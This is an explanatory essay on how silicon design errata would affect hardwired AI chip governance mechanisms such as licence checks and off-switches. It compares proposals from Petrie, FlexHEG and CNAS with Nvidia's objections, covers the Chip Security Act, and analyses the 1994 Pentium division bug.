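# Silicon errata and the cost of uncorrectable design mistakes in hardwired AI chip governance

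## How chip designs are made, fixed in silicon and corrected

A silicon erratum (plural errata) is a design mistake that makes a computer chip behave differently from its published specification. Every copy of that version of the chip contains it. Complex chips nearly always go on sale with errata, and their makers publish the known ones in lists called errata sheets. Where possible, the maker offers a workaround, which is a change to software, settings or firmware that avoids the mistake without changing the silicon. Firmware is low-level software stored on or beside a chip, and the maker can usually replace it after sale.

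Errata matter to AI policy because of proposals to build governance mechanisms into AI chips. These are features that enforce or report on rules about a chip's use, such as a licence check, a usage meter or a location check. Some proposals would put the mechanism in firmware. Others would hardwire it into the chip's circuits or read-only memory at manufacture, so that no later update could change it. Hardwiring makes the rule hard for a chip's owner to remove, but it also means that the maker can fully correct a mistake in the rule only by making new chips.

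### A chip that needs a licence

A simple mechanism, a chip that stops computing unless it holds a valid signed licence, illustrates the whole problem. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, sketched a security module of this sort. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows. Such a check needs an on-chip meter, and meters of this kind still lack working prototypes, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

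The most detailed account comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. There a licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks by which a chip times its work. The regulator signs the file with a private key, which is a secret number. The chip holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, it checks four things:

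1. The device number in the licence matches the chip's own.
2. The licence number is larger than the largest one the chip has used before.
3. The allowance is a sensible number, for instance not a negative one.
4. The signature fits both the file and the regulator's public key.

If all four conditions hold, the chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts computing. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence, resuming only if it finds one.

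Petrie wrote that version for firmware. A year later, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) moved the idea into the circuit, as thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block controls an essential operation and has the public key in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are part of the pattern printed at manufacture. The main hardwired design replaces the licence number with a random number that the block generates for each request, and a variant keeps a licence counter in one-way fuses. The example still uses numbered licences because they are easier to follow.

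### From text to silicon

Every chip begins as a specification, a document that states what the chip must do, how fast, and within what limits of power and area. Mistakes at this stage can be corrected by editing the document, though some edits are large. Choices such as how the parts of the chip exchange data affect everything that comes after, and UCD ASEEC's *ASIC Design Flow*, a teaching guide, warns that they are difficult to change later. The specification itself can also be wrong. If it doesn't say that a licence works only once, engineers can build a chip that matches it exactly and still lets an owner reuse one licence forever. This flaw would not be an erratum or appear on an errata sheet, because the chip meets its specification, but it would leave the regulator no better off than an erratum would.

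Engineers then write the design as register-transfer-level code, or RTL, which looks like a computer program but describes circuitry. One line of the licence check accepts a licence only if its number is greater than the last one used. If an engineer types "greater than or equal to" instead, a chip that has just used licence 7 will accept licence 7 again, as often as its owner likes. The mistake is a single extra character in the code, but the work needed to correct it changes at every later step.

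While the design is still text, fixing the bug takes a keystroke and another run of the tests. Finding it is harder. Engineers review the code, simulate it and apply formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that the design has a stated property for every possible input. Simulated tests have to be short because simulation is slow. Starting an operating system takes seconds on a finished chip but would take years on an RTL simulator (Mishra, Morad and Ziv, 2017, *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era*). Engineers can also load the design into reprogrammable chips, which run much faster but show far fewer of the internal signals and take some hours to recompile after a change. A tester who tries a fresh licence, a forged one and an old one (number 5, say) will see the right result each time, and will find the bug only by presenting number 7 twice in a row.

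Software next turns the RTL into logic gates, then turns the gates into the outlines of every transistor and wire, which TU Darmstadt's *SoC Design Flow* calls geometric shapes. Correcting a mistake at this stage means changing the RTL, redoing the affected part of the layout and repeating the checks on both.

The finished design then goes to the factory, a step called tapeout. Hu and Ash (2026) write in *Chat Debugging* that engineers can change anything about the chip before tapeout, much as they would change software, but that the step is irreversible. The factory makes a mask set, the patterned plates used to print the design onto silicon layer by layer, with the transistors at the bottom and the metal wiring above. Correcting even a single stray character in the design now requires a respin, in which the company sends a corrected design for manufacture with some or all of the masks replaced.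 If engineers can fix the mistake by rerouting wires among existing gates, they need new masks only for the metal layers. If the fix requires new transistors, they may need the whole set. Either way, the company has to pay and wait again, and the chips already made keep the mistake.

The first chips back from the factory, known as first silicon, run real software at full speed, which exposes mistakes that simulation had no time to reach. A mistake that has passed every check before manufacture is called an escape, and *Logic Bug Detection and Localization Using Symbolic Quick Error Detection* (2017) reports that some critical design bugs are found only in manufactured chips. Tracing an escape to its cause is slow because engineers can watch only a tiny share of a real chip's internal signals at once. They usually try to recreate the failure in a simulator, where they can see every signal.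 A respin for each bug would be too expensive, so, as Mishra and colleagues describe, engineers find a workaround for each one and go on testing the flawed chips. The corrections go into a later stepping, which is a numbered version of the silicon. Hu and Ash point out that a revision made before engineers understand the causes can lead to another revision, and Sarangi, Narayanasamy, Carneal and colleagues (2007) note in *Patching Processor Design Errors with Programmable Hardware* that a respin can introduce new errors.

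A hardwired licence check would complicate this stage. Engineers first start a new chip with most of its complex features turned off, including security, and bring them back step by step. If the licence check can't be turned off, a mistake that makes it reject valid licences would stop engineers from testing the rest of the chip. A test mode that turns the check off would avoid this, but anyone who found that mode after sale could use it to get round the licence requirement. Mishra and colleagues say that many well-known attacks have exploited features that designers put in for testing.

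When managers decide whether to begin mass production, they consider the number and type of bugs still turning up, the power, performance and electrical results, and the launch date, which the company may have set years before. They do not require the chip to be free of mistakes. Once production is running, correcting the silicon requires a new stepping, and the maker must decide whether to scrap the finished stock or sell it with the erratum listed on the errata sheet. Correcting the silicon after sale means replacing chips in customers' machines.

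Chipmakers often leave errata uncorrected in the silicon. In the specification update (Intel's name for an errata sheet) for its Core Series 3 processors, Intel (2026) gives each erratum one of three labels. "Planned Fix" means a future stepping may correct it, "Fixed" means Intel has dealt with it in hardware, firmware or software, and "No Fix" means Intel has no plans to fix it.

### Design mistakes, manufacturing defects and wear

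Chips also fail for reasons unrelated to their design. A speck of dust can break a wire during manufacture, and years of heat and current can wear out a transistor. These faults affect individual chips and are fixed by replacing the chip with another of the same model.

Chipmakers check for manufacturing defects separately from design errors. Yang (2010), in *Postsilicon Verification*, distinguishes between checking a design before manufacture, checking development chips, and testing each production chip as it comes off the line. The last test checks whether the factory built the chip as designed, so a chip built correctly from a flawed design passes.

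Replacing a chip with another of the same model does not remove a design mistake. Intel tells hardware and software designers to assume that every device of a given stepping has all of that stepping's documented errata. An owner who learns how to reuse licence 7 on one chip can therefore do it on every chip of that stepping, and can tell other people how. Some errata cause failures only under certain conditions. One on Intel's list hangs the system only when the processor is cold and a particular supply voltage is low, so most chips may never fail this way even though all of them have the flaw. Better factory testing does not reduce errata, because they are by definition mistakes in the design.

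### What the maker can still change after sale

Firmware is the easiest part to change. In Petrie's firmware version of the licence check, the maker removes the stray character by writing and signing a new release. The chip verifies the maker's signature before it starts and rejects firmware from anyone else. A counter that can only increase records the oldest release the chip will still load, which stops the owner from going back to the flawed one. This protection begins only when the owner installs the update and raises the counter, so an owner who never does can keep using the flawed release indefinitely.

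Many general-purpose processors also have loadable microcode, small internal instructions into which the processor translates the more complicated instructions of ordinary programs. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2019) describes how a patch works. The original microcode sits in read-only memory, with a small writable memory beside it. When the processor reaches an address that the patch marks, it takes its instructions from the writable memory instead. That memory empties when the power goes off, so the machine has to reload the patch at every start. Space for patches is limited, the extra checks can slow the processor, and some mistakes cannot be patched. A microcode patch also could not correct a licence check built purely from fixed logic, because the check would not use microcode.

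Configuration bits are switches inside the chip that firmware sets at start-up. Sarangi and colleagues found that makers often use them to disable a faulty feature, with some loss of performance or function. Makers also recommend changes to compilers and operating systems so that programs avoid the sequence of events that triggers a mistake. Neither remedy suits a licence check well. A bit that turned off the check would help customers whose chips wrongly refused to run, but it would also be the first thing that anyone trying to evade the rule would look for. A software workaround depends on the owner running the altered software.

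Updates can change only what the designers made adjustable in advance. The logic gates, their wiring and mask ROM are permanent. Petrie puts the regulator's public key in mask ROM so that nobody can misconfigure it later, but if the matching private key leaks, no update can replace the public key. Fuses are a partial exception because the maker, or the chip itself, can blow each one after manufacture, though nobody can restore it. They suit device numbers, counters that only rise, and small corrections.

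MITRE's *CWE-1310*, an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, covers read-only code that its maker cannot patch. It notes that patches made with fuses are limited in size and number, and that some of the circuitry or code that authenticates patches cannot itself be patched. Its example is a line of RTL that should choose between an ordinary ROM and a patchable one. The faulty line selects the ordinary ROM in both cases, so the chip never reads its patchable ROM.

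### Failing open and failing closed

The licence 7 mistake is a case of failing open, meaning that the defect lets a chip do what the rule forbids. The chip's owner loses nothing and may gain a good deal. The harm falls on those who rely on the rule, such as a regulator, the other parties to an international agreement, or the public it was supposed to protect, and they may not know about it. MITRE's *CWE-636* lists a false sense of security among the consequences of failing open, though it uses the term more narrowly, for products that fall back to a less secure state after an error. The regulator cannot repair the damage on its own, because an owner with one valid licence never needs to ask for another. Even in the firmware version, where a correction exists, the owner has a reason not to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for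 future chip purchases.

A different mistake in the same line of RTL makes the chip fail closed, meaning that it stops doing what the rule allows. Suppose the engineer provides only eight wires for the licence number. Eight binary digits can express the numbers from 0 to 255, so licence 256 reads as 0. The chip rejects it because 0 is not larger than 255, and it will reject every later licence because no eight-digit binary number exceeds 255. If the regulator issues one licence a day, starting from number 1, each chip works correctly for more than eight months and then stops permanently, at the same time as every other chip that entered service with it.

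In this case, the mistake harms customers who followed the rule and anyone who depends on the services they run. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the security blocks could stop legitimate use, but expects the techniques that work for a chip's other components to keep the risk down. If someone spots the eight-wire mistake early, the regulator can use up the numbers more slowly by putting a larger allowance in each remaining licence, though it then loses some of its power to cut a chip off quickly.

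Security engineers have traditionally preferred systems that fail closed, because people notice a wrongful refusal at once, while a wrongful permission can go unnoticed through years of normal use. Massacci, of the University of Trento, objects that refusing access counts as safe only under an unstated assumption about the system's purpose. That assumption is open to dispute for AI chips. A regulator who fears a dangerous training run may regard a halted chip as the safe outcome, but a hospital whose software runs on the same chip will not.

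Adding more copies of the check does not help with either failure. Petrie's thousands of blocks defend against an attacker who has to disable them one by one, but if they all come from the same RTL, they all contain the same mistake. Petrie also proposes mixing several block designs in one chip, so that no single vulnerability unlocks all of it. This makes the chip less likely to fail open, because an owner has to get past every design. It also makes the chip more likely to fail closed, because each block controls an essential function and a single design that wrongly rejects valid licences can stop the whole chip.

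## Three views on building governance rules into silicon

People who design or study governance mechanisms disagree about how much of a mechanism should be permanent. Some would fix the check in the chip's circuits so nobody can alter it after manufacture. Others want a mechanism operators can revise, because the rules will need changing and the code will need repairs. Nvidia, the American company that designs the H100 and other AI chips, opposes building in any feature that could disable a chip. Some people support both fixed and changeable mechanisms. Petrie, who proposed the hardwired off-switch, also wrote the firmware design and was first author of a detailed proposal for changeable rules.

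### The case for fixed circuits

If a maker can update a mechanism, so can anyone who gets control of the maker's update process. Petrie warned in the 2024 paper on firmware licensing that attackers who could load their own firmware could "circumvent the entire mechanism". The maker can guard against this by signing each release, but the scheme then depends on one private key. Anyone who steals that key can make altered firmware look genuine, and a dishonest employee can hide a back door in a real release.

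Updates can also introduce flaws by accident. Suppose version 3 is sound and version 4 has a flaw that lets owners skip the licence check. An owner still running version 3 can install version 4 on purpose, refuse version 5, and use the flaw indefinitely. The maker therefore has to get every release right. A check built in fixed logic avoids this risk because it is never updated. It also has no firmware-signing key to steal, although a thief could still steal the key that signs its licences.

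Petrie recommended starting with firmware anyway. Within about a year, it could reach chips already sold. A sturdier hardware version using the same licence files could follow on new chips in two to four years.

In 2025, Petrie cited physical attacks as the reason to go beyond firmware. A firmware lock depends on a few components, which someone with the chip on a workbench can target. One is the memory that records used licences. An attacker who restores its old contents can reuse an old licence. The attacks that matter most are those that are cheap to repeat on thousands of chips, a principle Petrie took from an earlier report by Gabriel Kulp, Lennart Heim and colleagues.

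*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a design meant to make every attack hard to repeat. The chip has thousands of security blocks, and each independently keeps the logic it controls switched off until it has an allowance. To get one, the block sends a random number, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, who signs a licence valid only for that number. The allowance runs down with each operation and disappears when the power goes off.

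The logic can be very simple, such as a switch that sends data left or right according to the first digit of its address, as long as the chip can't work without it. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch because the chip stops unless someone keeps approving it. A switch that needed an "off" signal would fail against a smuggled chip, which may be in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

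Petrie's design is meant to reverse the usual advantage attackers have in computer security, where one success is enough. An attacker has to get past thousands of separate circuits without damaging the working logic packed around them. A sudden change in voltage might make one block skip its check, but such tricks are unreliable and would have to succeed thousands of times. A focused ion beam can rewire a circuit directly, but the features on advanced chips are smaller than most of these tools can resolve. Petrie mainly has in mind a secret project with a billion dollars and good engineers, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips, though a government with its own chip industry would be harder to stop.

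The blocks are also small, which is the part of the argument most relevant to errata, because engineers can examine one block far more closely than a whole chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which makes a block of at most 40,000 transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the chip.

A small arithmetic error in the paper shows how easy such mistakes are to make. Petrie estimates that a new random number has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching one already licensed, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. The inputs listed for that total multiply to 3.6 trillion. The error is harmless because the smaller total makes a match less likely.

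Another calculation overestimates how long an attack would take. Petrie suggests adding some blocks that use no cryptography, in case someone breaks the mathematics behind the signatures. Each would hold 10,000 secret binary digits that the authoriser also knows. Each request would list 50 of them at random, and the licence would have to supply their values. After five years of monthly licences, an eavesdropper would have seen up to half of the secret, so a typical request would leave 25 digits to guess. Petrie estimates that this would take 2²⁵ tries, or about a year at one try a second. But an attacker who gets a new request after each failure would need much less time, because some requests happen to list mostly digits that are already exposed. For each digit, the attacker knows the value half the time and guesses correctly half of the rest, which gives a chance of 3/4. The chance of getting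 all 50 right is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million, which takes about three weeks at one try a second. An engineer could easily fix this in the design by requesting more digits or by keeping the same request until someone answers it correctly, but nobody could fix it in blocks already manufactured.

These variants are sketches, and no one has yet built the main design. In a 2026 survey, Ansari calls Petrie's the most detailed proposal for a hardware kill switch and describes hardware enforcement as largely theoretical. Adoption would also be slow, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, and then more time to displace older chips that lack the blocks.

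### The case for rules that can change

Petrie's block enforces one rule, that a chip without a licence does not compute. The regulator still decides who gets licences, how large they are and how often they expire, so much of the policy stays adjustable. But the block can't distinguish a dangerous training run from a weather forecast, so a rule that depended on the difference would need different circuits.

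Supporters of changeable mechanisms doubt that anyone can choose the right rule in advance. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) call this difficulty a perennial problem in governing technology in *Interim Report*, their proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this secure processor, which could block or encrypt it. The rules would be in the processor's firmware, and might cap the computation in a training run, limit the size of its dataset, or require developers to build a standard safety evaluation into large runs. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the secrets inside and permanently disable the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

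The proposal addresses each danger of updating. To guard against a stolen key, the processor would accept a new release only if enough of the authorised parties (say, five out of seven) had signed it, and those parties could be different countries. The code would be open, so that owners could inspect and compile it themselves. If an owner refused updates, the processor would stop the AI chip unless a new release arrived at regular intervals, such as every three months. An owner who moved to the flawed version 4 could then use it for only a few months, unless the flaw also let the owner escape the deadline.

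Compulsory updates create a different fear, that governments will keep tightening the rules and owners will be unable to refuse. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting every chip return to one permanently approved firmware version with minimal rules, perhaps only a limit on how many chips can work together in a cluster. This protects owners, but it makes any mistake in that version as permanent as one in the circuit. If the approved firmware miscounts the chips in a cluster, no later release can stop owners from going back to it.

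Part of FlexHEG would still be hardwired, including the circuits that check the signatures on updates and cut off the AI chip when the processor signals them to. An erratum in those circuits could prevent updates from fixing the mechanism. FlexHEG therefore reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the hardware that has to be right the first time. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible but uncertain how secure it can be. They expect development to take several years, and have begun with a prototype that uses off-the-shelf parts, costs under $5,000 a unit, and does not meet all their security requirements.

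CNAS arrived at a similar design, in which a security module blocks the chip unless its firmware is valid and current. If someone finds a vulnerability, "users would have no choice but to update to patched versions". CNAS puts more weight on the order in which governments introduce the parts. They would start with firmware carrying an early form of licence, on chips already bound for places where smuggling is likely. They would then add hardware that visibly shows tampering, which is enough where inspectors can visit. Full tamper-proofing would come with later generations of chips. CNAS estimated that the necessary hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

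At each stage, governments would rely on the mechanism only where it could withstand the likely attackers. The US Department of Commerce would consider a chip's security features when deciding which countries could receive it, while another agency paid outsiders to look for flaws. This approach should appeal to anyone worried about errata because it gives mistakes time to surface while less depends on the mechanism and more of it is still firmware. CNAS adds that governments could require the features now and leave them switched off until they are needed. That would weaken the benefit of starting early, because features that are switched off get little use, so their mistakes are less likely to be found before an emergency.

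### The case against any disabling feature

Nvidia set out its objection in August 2025, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It had a particular reason to speak because a Chinese regulator had just summoned it over alleged security risks in its AI chips. MLex reported the summons in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) and identified the statement's writer as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer.

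In its statement, Nvidia notes that its chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar, traffic-management systems and self-driving cars, as well as data centres. It argues that a feature that can disable them is dangerous in all of those places at once, whoever is supposed to control it. It says good security uses many layers so that no single weakness can shut a system down, and a kill switch deliberately creates such a weakness. The company cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 with built-in official access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

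Nvidia also objects to permanence, with an argument close to the one about errata. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown processor vulnerabilities, governments and companies worked quickly to remove the danger. Nvidia says that hardwiring a kill switch would instead create "a permanent flaw beyond user control, and an open invitation for disaster". It rejects the comparison with software that lets people find or erase a lost phone, because that software is optional and the phone's owner controls it. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

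Some of this criticism doesn't apply to what Petrie and CNAS proposed. Nvidia describes controls that disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge or consent, but a licence requirement would be public, and Petrie's blocks don't use an "off" signal. The buyer would still depend on someone else's continuing approval, though, which is the main point of the parking-brake complaint.

The warning about single weaknesses is harder to answer. Using thousands of blocks removes the single point of failure from the chip, but the authoriser's private key is still one. Petrie acknowledges that anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and that anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. The proposed protections are keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These make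 a disaster less likely and smaller, but it would still be irreversible because the matching public keys are part of the circuit.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in making this objection, since customers who fear a kill switch may buy elsewhere. It has also limited what customers do with its products before. In 2021 it placed restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, which Petrie thinks were probably harder to build than a firmware licence would be. Neither point shows that the objection is wrong.

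By late 2026, Nvidia had moved some way towards monitoring. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports compulsory location checks, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately the company could build such checks. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. In March its trade association had called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

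Then, on November 30, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks where chips are and whether they are genuine. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. The software is not a kill switch, and Nvidia can correct it whenever it finds a mistake. But it is no longer optional for those customers, and in 2025 Nvidia had distinguished phone-tracking software from hardware controls on the grounds that the phone software was optional. Nvidia's position now allows compulsory software checks for the customers covered, which does not conflict with its objection to hardwired disabling features.

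### What Congress may require

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, is meant to detect chips that smugglers have diverted to countries such as China, but it leaves the method open. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify, as would a system in which the chip answers signals that reveal its location, which Newsroom America describes as the toughest option. On Rehman's reading, any one of the methods is enough, and the Department of Commerce chooses which. The quoted text requires a way to verify whether a chip has been diverted, but not a way to turn it off.

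The timetable also favours methods that need no new circuits. Commerce would have to impose the first requirement within a year of the bill becoming law, using techniques already feasible on the day of enactment. Designing a new chip after that day would take too long. Commerce could require new hardware later. It would have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms and up to two more to require any it judges appropriate, though it could decide to require none. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, such a requirement could arrive as late as the end of 2030.

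Under another provision, exporters and others would have to tell Commerce when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, and the rule must allow reasonable time to "verify or repair the chip security mechanism". That allowance is sensible for software or a broken part, but it's much harder to apply to an erratum in fixed circuitry, which no customer could repair.

The bill was close to passing in early December. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the bill's supporters needed. The other two bills deal with sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not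 released the final text, which may differ from the March version.

### Where the views part

An open-ended law leaves officials and chipmakers to choose between fixed and changeable mechanisms. They disagree partly about values, such as how far to trust governments with the power to stop other people's computers, and partly about four questions of fact.

1. How often do chip designs contain mistakes that get past every check before manufacture? Permanence costs little if such mistakes are rare. If nearly every design has some, a hardwired mechanism needs a reason to be the exception.

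2. Does a small and thoroughly proved block escape the usual rate? Petrie's case depends heavily on this, since copies of one block share its mistakes, however many there are. FlexHEG depends on it too, for the circuits that its updates cannot reach. The answer has to cover the block's specification and its connections to the rest of the chip, because a proof about the block alone can leave out both.

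3. Can the maker repair a defect without new silicon? Supporters of changeable mechanisms assume that it usually can. A repair also has to reach the owners who benefit from the defect, and it must not give attackers another way in.

4. What does new silicon cost, in money and in time? A respin before the chip goes on sale is a very different matter from replacing chips in customers' machines. After a sale, someone also has to decide whether the flawed chips may keep running until their replacements arrive, and who pays for them.

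## The Pentium division bug of 1994

In 1994, owners of computers with Intel's Pentium processor learned that it sometimes divided numbers incorrectly. Engineers call the mistake the FDIV bug, after the processor's instruction for dividing numbers with a fractional part. Intel could not correct it in chips it had already sold. It eventually offered to replace all of those chips, and set aside $475 million to cover the replacements and its unsold stock.

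The case is relevant to Petrie's hope that a small block is easier to get right than a whole chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (Ken Shirriff, 2024) traces the mistake to a lookup table with roughly 4,900 places for transistors, on a chip with 3.1 million transistors. Shirriff worked out the table's contents by examining the silicon under a microscope. Petrie allows up to 40,000 transistors for one security block. Intel made the mistake even though other companies had already built dividers of this type and several published papers explained the mathematics.

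### Choosing digits from a table

The hard part of long division is choosing each digit of the answer. Intel's previous processor, the 486, worked out one binary digit per clock cycle. The Pentium worked in base 4, where each digit represents two binary digits, so it divided twice as fast. Its method is called SRT, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s.

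Ordinary base 4 uses the digits 0 to 3, but the Pentium's version of SRT uses −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A negative digit can correct an earlier digit that was too high. At each step, the divider multiplies the divisor by the chosen digit and subtracts the result from the partial remainder, which is what is left of the number being divided. It then multiplies the new remainder by 4 for the next step.

Dividing 2.25 by 1.5 shows how two different first digits can lead to the same answer. If the first digit is 1, the divider subtracts 1.5, which leaves 0.75, and multiplies by 4 to get 3. The next digit is 2, which leaves nothing, so the answer is 1 + 2/4, or 1.5. If the first digit is 2, the divider subtracts 3, which leaves −0.75, and multiplies by 4 to get −3. The next digit is −2, which also leaves nothing, so the answer is 2 − 2/4, again 1.5.

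Some choices are too far off for later digits to correct. If p is the partial remainder, d the divisor and q the chosen digit, each step replaces p with 4(p − qd). The largest remainder the method can handle is 8/3 of the divisor. At that limit, choosing 2 gives 4(8d/3 − 2d) = 8d/3, so the remainder stays at the limit. Any smaller digit pushes it over, and the divider never recovers. The digits that work depend on the ratio of p to d:

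| Ratio p/d | Digits that work |
|---|---|
| 5/3 to 8/3 | 2 |
| 4/3 to 5/3 | 1 or 2 |
| 2/3 to 4/3 | 1 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 or 1 |
| −1/3 to 1/3 | 0 |

Negative ratios follow the same pattern with the signs reversed.

Because the ranges overlap, the divider can choose a digit from rough values of the remainder p and the divisor d. The Pentium looked the digit up in a table of 2,048 cells. The table's 16 columns, each 1/16 wide, covered the divisor, which the chip scaled to lie between 1 and 2. Its 128 rows, each 1/8 high, covered the remainders the circuits could hold, from −8 to just under 8. In a working divider, the remainder never exceeds 8/3 of the divisor in magnitude, so the divider never uses the cells at the top and bottom of the table, which Intel filled with 0.

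### One boundary in the wrong place

A shortcut in the Pentium's arithmetic made the table harder to get right. Adding long numbers is slow because a carry may have to pass through every digit, as it does in 99,999 + 1. The Pentium used a carry-save adder, which stores the carries as a separate number and adds them in later, so the partial remainder was always in two parts. To find the right row of the table, the Pentium truncated both parts and added them, which could give too low a result. For example, truncating 3.6 and 2.7 to whole numbers and adding them gives 5, although the true sum is 6.3. In the same way, a lookup could land one cell, or 1/8, below the right one.

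A remainder just above the table's border between the 1s and the 2s might land one cell low and get a 1, which is harmless only if 1 also works for that remainder. The designers therefore had to lower the upper limit for the 1s by 1/8.

The line at the top of the 2s needed different treatment. A remainder near this limit can land one cell low and still get a 2, but an accurate lookup lands in the top cell, so that cell must also hold a 2. Intel's table set this line 1/8 too low. Shirriff found that this left 16 entries at 0 that should have been 2, and that real divisions could reach five of them.

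Pratt (1995) worked out in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* what happened when a division reached a table entry that wrongly held 0. Suppose the divisor is 21/16 and the remainder is at its limit, 8/3 × 21/16 = 7/2. The divider should read 2 from the table and subtract 2 × 21/16 = 21/8, which leaves 7/8, then multiply by 4 to get 7/2 again. With a 0 in the table, it subtracts nothing and multiplies 7/2 by 4 to get 14. Its circuits can't hold a number that large, so 14 wraps round to 14 − 16 = −2.

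This is a normal value for a remainder, so the later steps run as usual and nothing signals an error. The divider continues as though the remainder had been −1/2 instead of 7/2, so it has lost exactly 4. These figures are for a divisor at the limit of 21/16, which just misses the bad entry. A division that fails has a divisor slightly below 21/16 and loses the same amount.

### Why only one division in nine billion failed

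With so many entries missing, Shirriff would have expected about one division in 1,000 to go wrong. The actual rate for random numbers was about one in 9 billion, because of a coincidence in the rest of the table. Where two digits would work, Intel's table tended to hold the higher one, which subtracts more and pulls the remainder away from the top of the table. When Shirriff simulated the divider with perfectly accurate lookups, it never reached a missing entry.

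The carry-save adder made five of the missing entries reachable, but only rarely. A lookup that lands one cell low sometimes picks the lower of two valid digits, which subtracts less and leaves a larger remainder for the next step. Several of these lookups in a row could raise the remainder enough to reach a missing entry.

Pratt found that the error could happen only when the divisor was less than 1/1,024 below one of five values: 18/16, 21/16, 24/16, 27/16 or 30/16. About one random divisor in 200 meets this condition, and about one in 40 million divisions by such divisors goes wrong.

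However, real calculations do not use random numbers. Pratt ran a test that began with only the number 1 and combined the results at random by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. In the first 50 million divisions, 12 went wrong, or about one in 4 million. Errors also spread as later calculations reused bad results. After one more bad division, Pratt recorded a short burst of some 1,700 further errors, during which the divider made no new mistakes.

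Pratt found a much higher error rate when dividing whole numbers up to 100 that had each been reduced by a millionth, such as 4.999999 divided by 14.999999. About one in 400 of these divisions had an error of at least one part in a million. When scaled to lie between 1 and 2, 14.999999 falls just below 30/16, one of the five dangerous values. Shirriff calls such examples contrived, because anyone whose data is already off by a millionth has little reason to worry about another small error. That is a fair point about spreadsheets, but someone trying to get past a licence check would choose such inputs on purpose.

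### How an outsider found the worst case

Tim Coe, who designed floating-point hardware at Vitesse Semiconductor, worked out the fault from the Pentium's wrong answers alone. Another engineer, Andreas Kaiser, had found 23 numbers whose reciprocals came out wrong. Coe saw that most of them fitted one formula, 3 times a power of two minus some smaller amounts. Some of the exponents in the formula changed in steps of two, which suggested that the divider worked in base 4. The rarity of the errors suggested a carry-save adder, which stores the remainder in two parts that would seldom both contain long runs of ones at the same time.

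Coe then wrote a simulation of the divider, adjusted it until it matched the Pentium's behaviour, and noted which table entries had to be wrong. Shirriff later confirmed from the silicon that Coe had wrongly guessed that the table had only six columns, but the simulation still predicted most of the known errors. It also led Coe to a much larger error, in 4195835 ÷ 3145727. The correct answer begins 1.33382, but a flawed Pentium gave 1.33374. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, describes this as the worst known case for a single division.

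Coe's example can be traced to the missing entry by hand. The divisor, 3145727, is one less than 3 × 2²⁰, so when scaled it falls just below 24/16. If a faulty Pentium divides 4195835 by 3145727, multiplies the answer by 3145727 and subtracts the result from 4195835, it gives 256 instead of 0. The 256 comes from the 4 lost at the ninth digit, the earliest point at which Pratt found an error possible. By then the divider has multiplied the remainder by 4 eight times, so the lost 4 equals 4/4⁸, or 1/2¹⁴, on the divider's internal scale. The divider had scaled 4195835 down by 2²², so on the original scale the loss is 2²² ÷ 2¹⁴, or 256.

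Coe did all this without Intel's design files. The owner of a chip with a flawed licence check could study the flaw the same way, by collecting cases where the check behaves oddly and building a model that explains them.

### Competing accounts of the cause

Intel published its explanation in November 1994. According to Intel, engineers had calculated the table correctly, but an error in the script they wrote to copy the entries into the circuit left a few of them out.

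Pratt already doubted Intel's statement in 1995, and suggested that someone had lowered the top line by mistake, along with the lines that did need lowering. Shirriff's reading of the silicon supports this. The edge of the 2s closely follows the wrongly lowered line across the whole table, which a copying error would be unlikely to produce. Shirriff suspects that Intel's statement was technically true but misleading, because the "script" may have been the program that calculated the table.

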